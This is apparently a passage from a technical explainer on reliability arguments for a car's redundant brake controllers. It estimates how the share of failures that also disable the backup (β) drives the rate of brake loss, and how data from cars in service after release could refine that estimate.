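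Neither result provides a value for β, because the injections disabled only the main controller and the older cars had no backup. IEC 61508's checklist gives 1% to 10% for sensors, but the value for the brake controllers might be lower or higher, so the table uses a range. Its lowest rates assume that a working backup always takes over and that the main controller fails as rarely as the records allow. Its highest rates use the upper limits for both the chance that a working backup doesn't take over and the main controller's failure rate.

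| Share of failures that also disable the backup (β) | Lowest rate of brake loss per billion hours | Highest rate of brake loss per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 16 | 58 |
| 10% | 160 | 530 |

If the controllers never share a cause of failure, the car easily meets the target of 10. If 0.1% of main-controller failures also disable the backup (β = 0.1%), the car narrowly misses the target at the upper limit, and if β is 1%, it misses even on the most favourable assumptions. To support the claim, the manufacturer has to show that β is below about 0.09%, or fewer than one main-controller failure in 1,100.

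β affects the result far more than the other inputs do. The uncertainty in the failure rate changes the result by a factor of about three, whereas raising β from 0.1% to 10% increases the highest rate fiftyfold. More injections of the same kind would hardly help. With β at 1%, ten times as many clean runs would lower the highest rate only from 58 to 53.

Engineers can reduce β by giving the controllers separate power supplies and connectors, and then inject the remaining shared causes, such as heat or water, to see whether both controllers fail. Each test supports a claim about the cause injected. Showing that all shared causes together account for less than 0.09% of failures is much harder, because engineers may not have identified them all. Before release, the manufacturer could defend the tolerance claim for the kinds of failure it injected. It could also make a conditional rate claim,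 that the car meets the target if β is below 0.09%.

The injected failures might also leave out a kind of failure that occurs in service. Suppose that in 5% of real failures the main controller keeps sending plausible but wrong commands, so the backup never detects the failure. This would be as dangerous as a β of 5%. There is a 54% chance that none of the 12 recorded failures would be of this kind, in which case the manufacturer might never think to inject it.

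### Correcting the argument after release

Cars in service can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the manufacturer sells 100,000 cars and each drives 500 hours a year, for a total of 50 million hours. At 3 failures per million hours, the fleet would have about 150 main-controller failures a year. Each one would test whether the backup works when the main controller fails from a real cause rather than an injected fault.

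If β is 10%, about 15 of those failures would also disable the backup, and the first would occur after about three and a half weeks on average. If β is 1%, the average wait would be eight months. Confirming that the car meets the target would take six years, because the rule of three requires 300 million fleet hours without a brake loss. Monitoring can therefore reveal a badly wrong β quickly, but the manufacturer would rely on an unproven value for years.

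The manufacturer should also examine each failure of the main controller, before any car loses its brakes, and check whether the cause affected the backup too. If 3 of the 150 failures came from water in a connector next to the backup's connector, that cause alone could put β as high as 2%, even if the backup worked each time. Engineers could then redesign the connector and test the new one by injecting water into it. This analysis requires the cars to record the state of both controllers whenever either fails.

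A year of data would improve the other inputs as well. With 150 failures instead of 12, the limits on the failure rate would narrow to 2.5 and 3.5 per million hours. A kind of failure that makes up 5% of the total would have only about one chance in 2,200 of not appearing in the data. Once it appeared, the manufacturer could add it to the fault model and test whether the backup can handle it.
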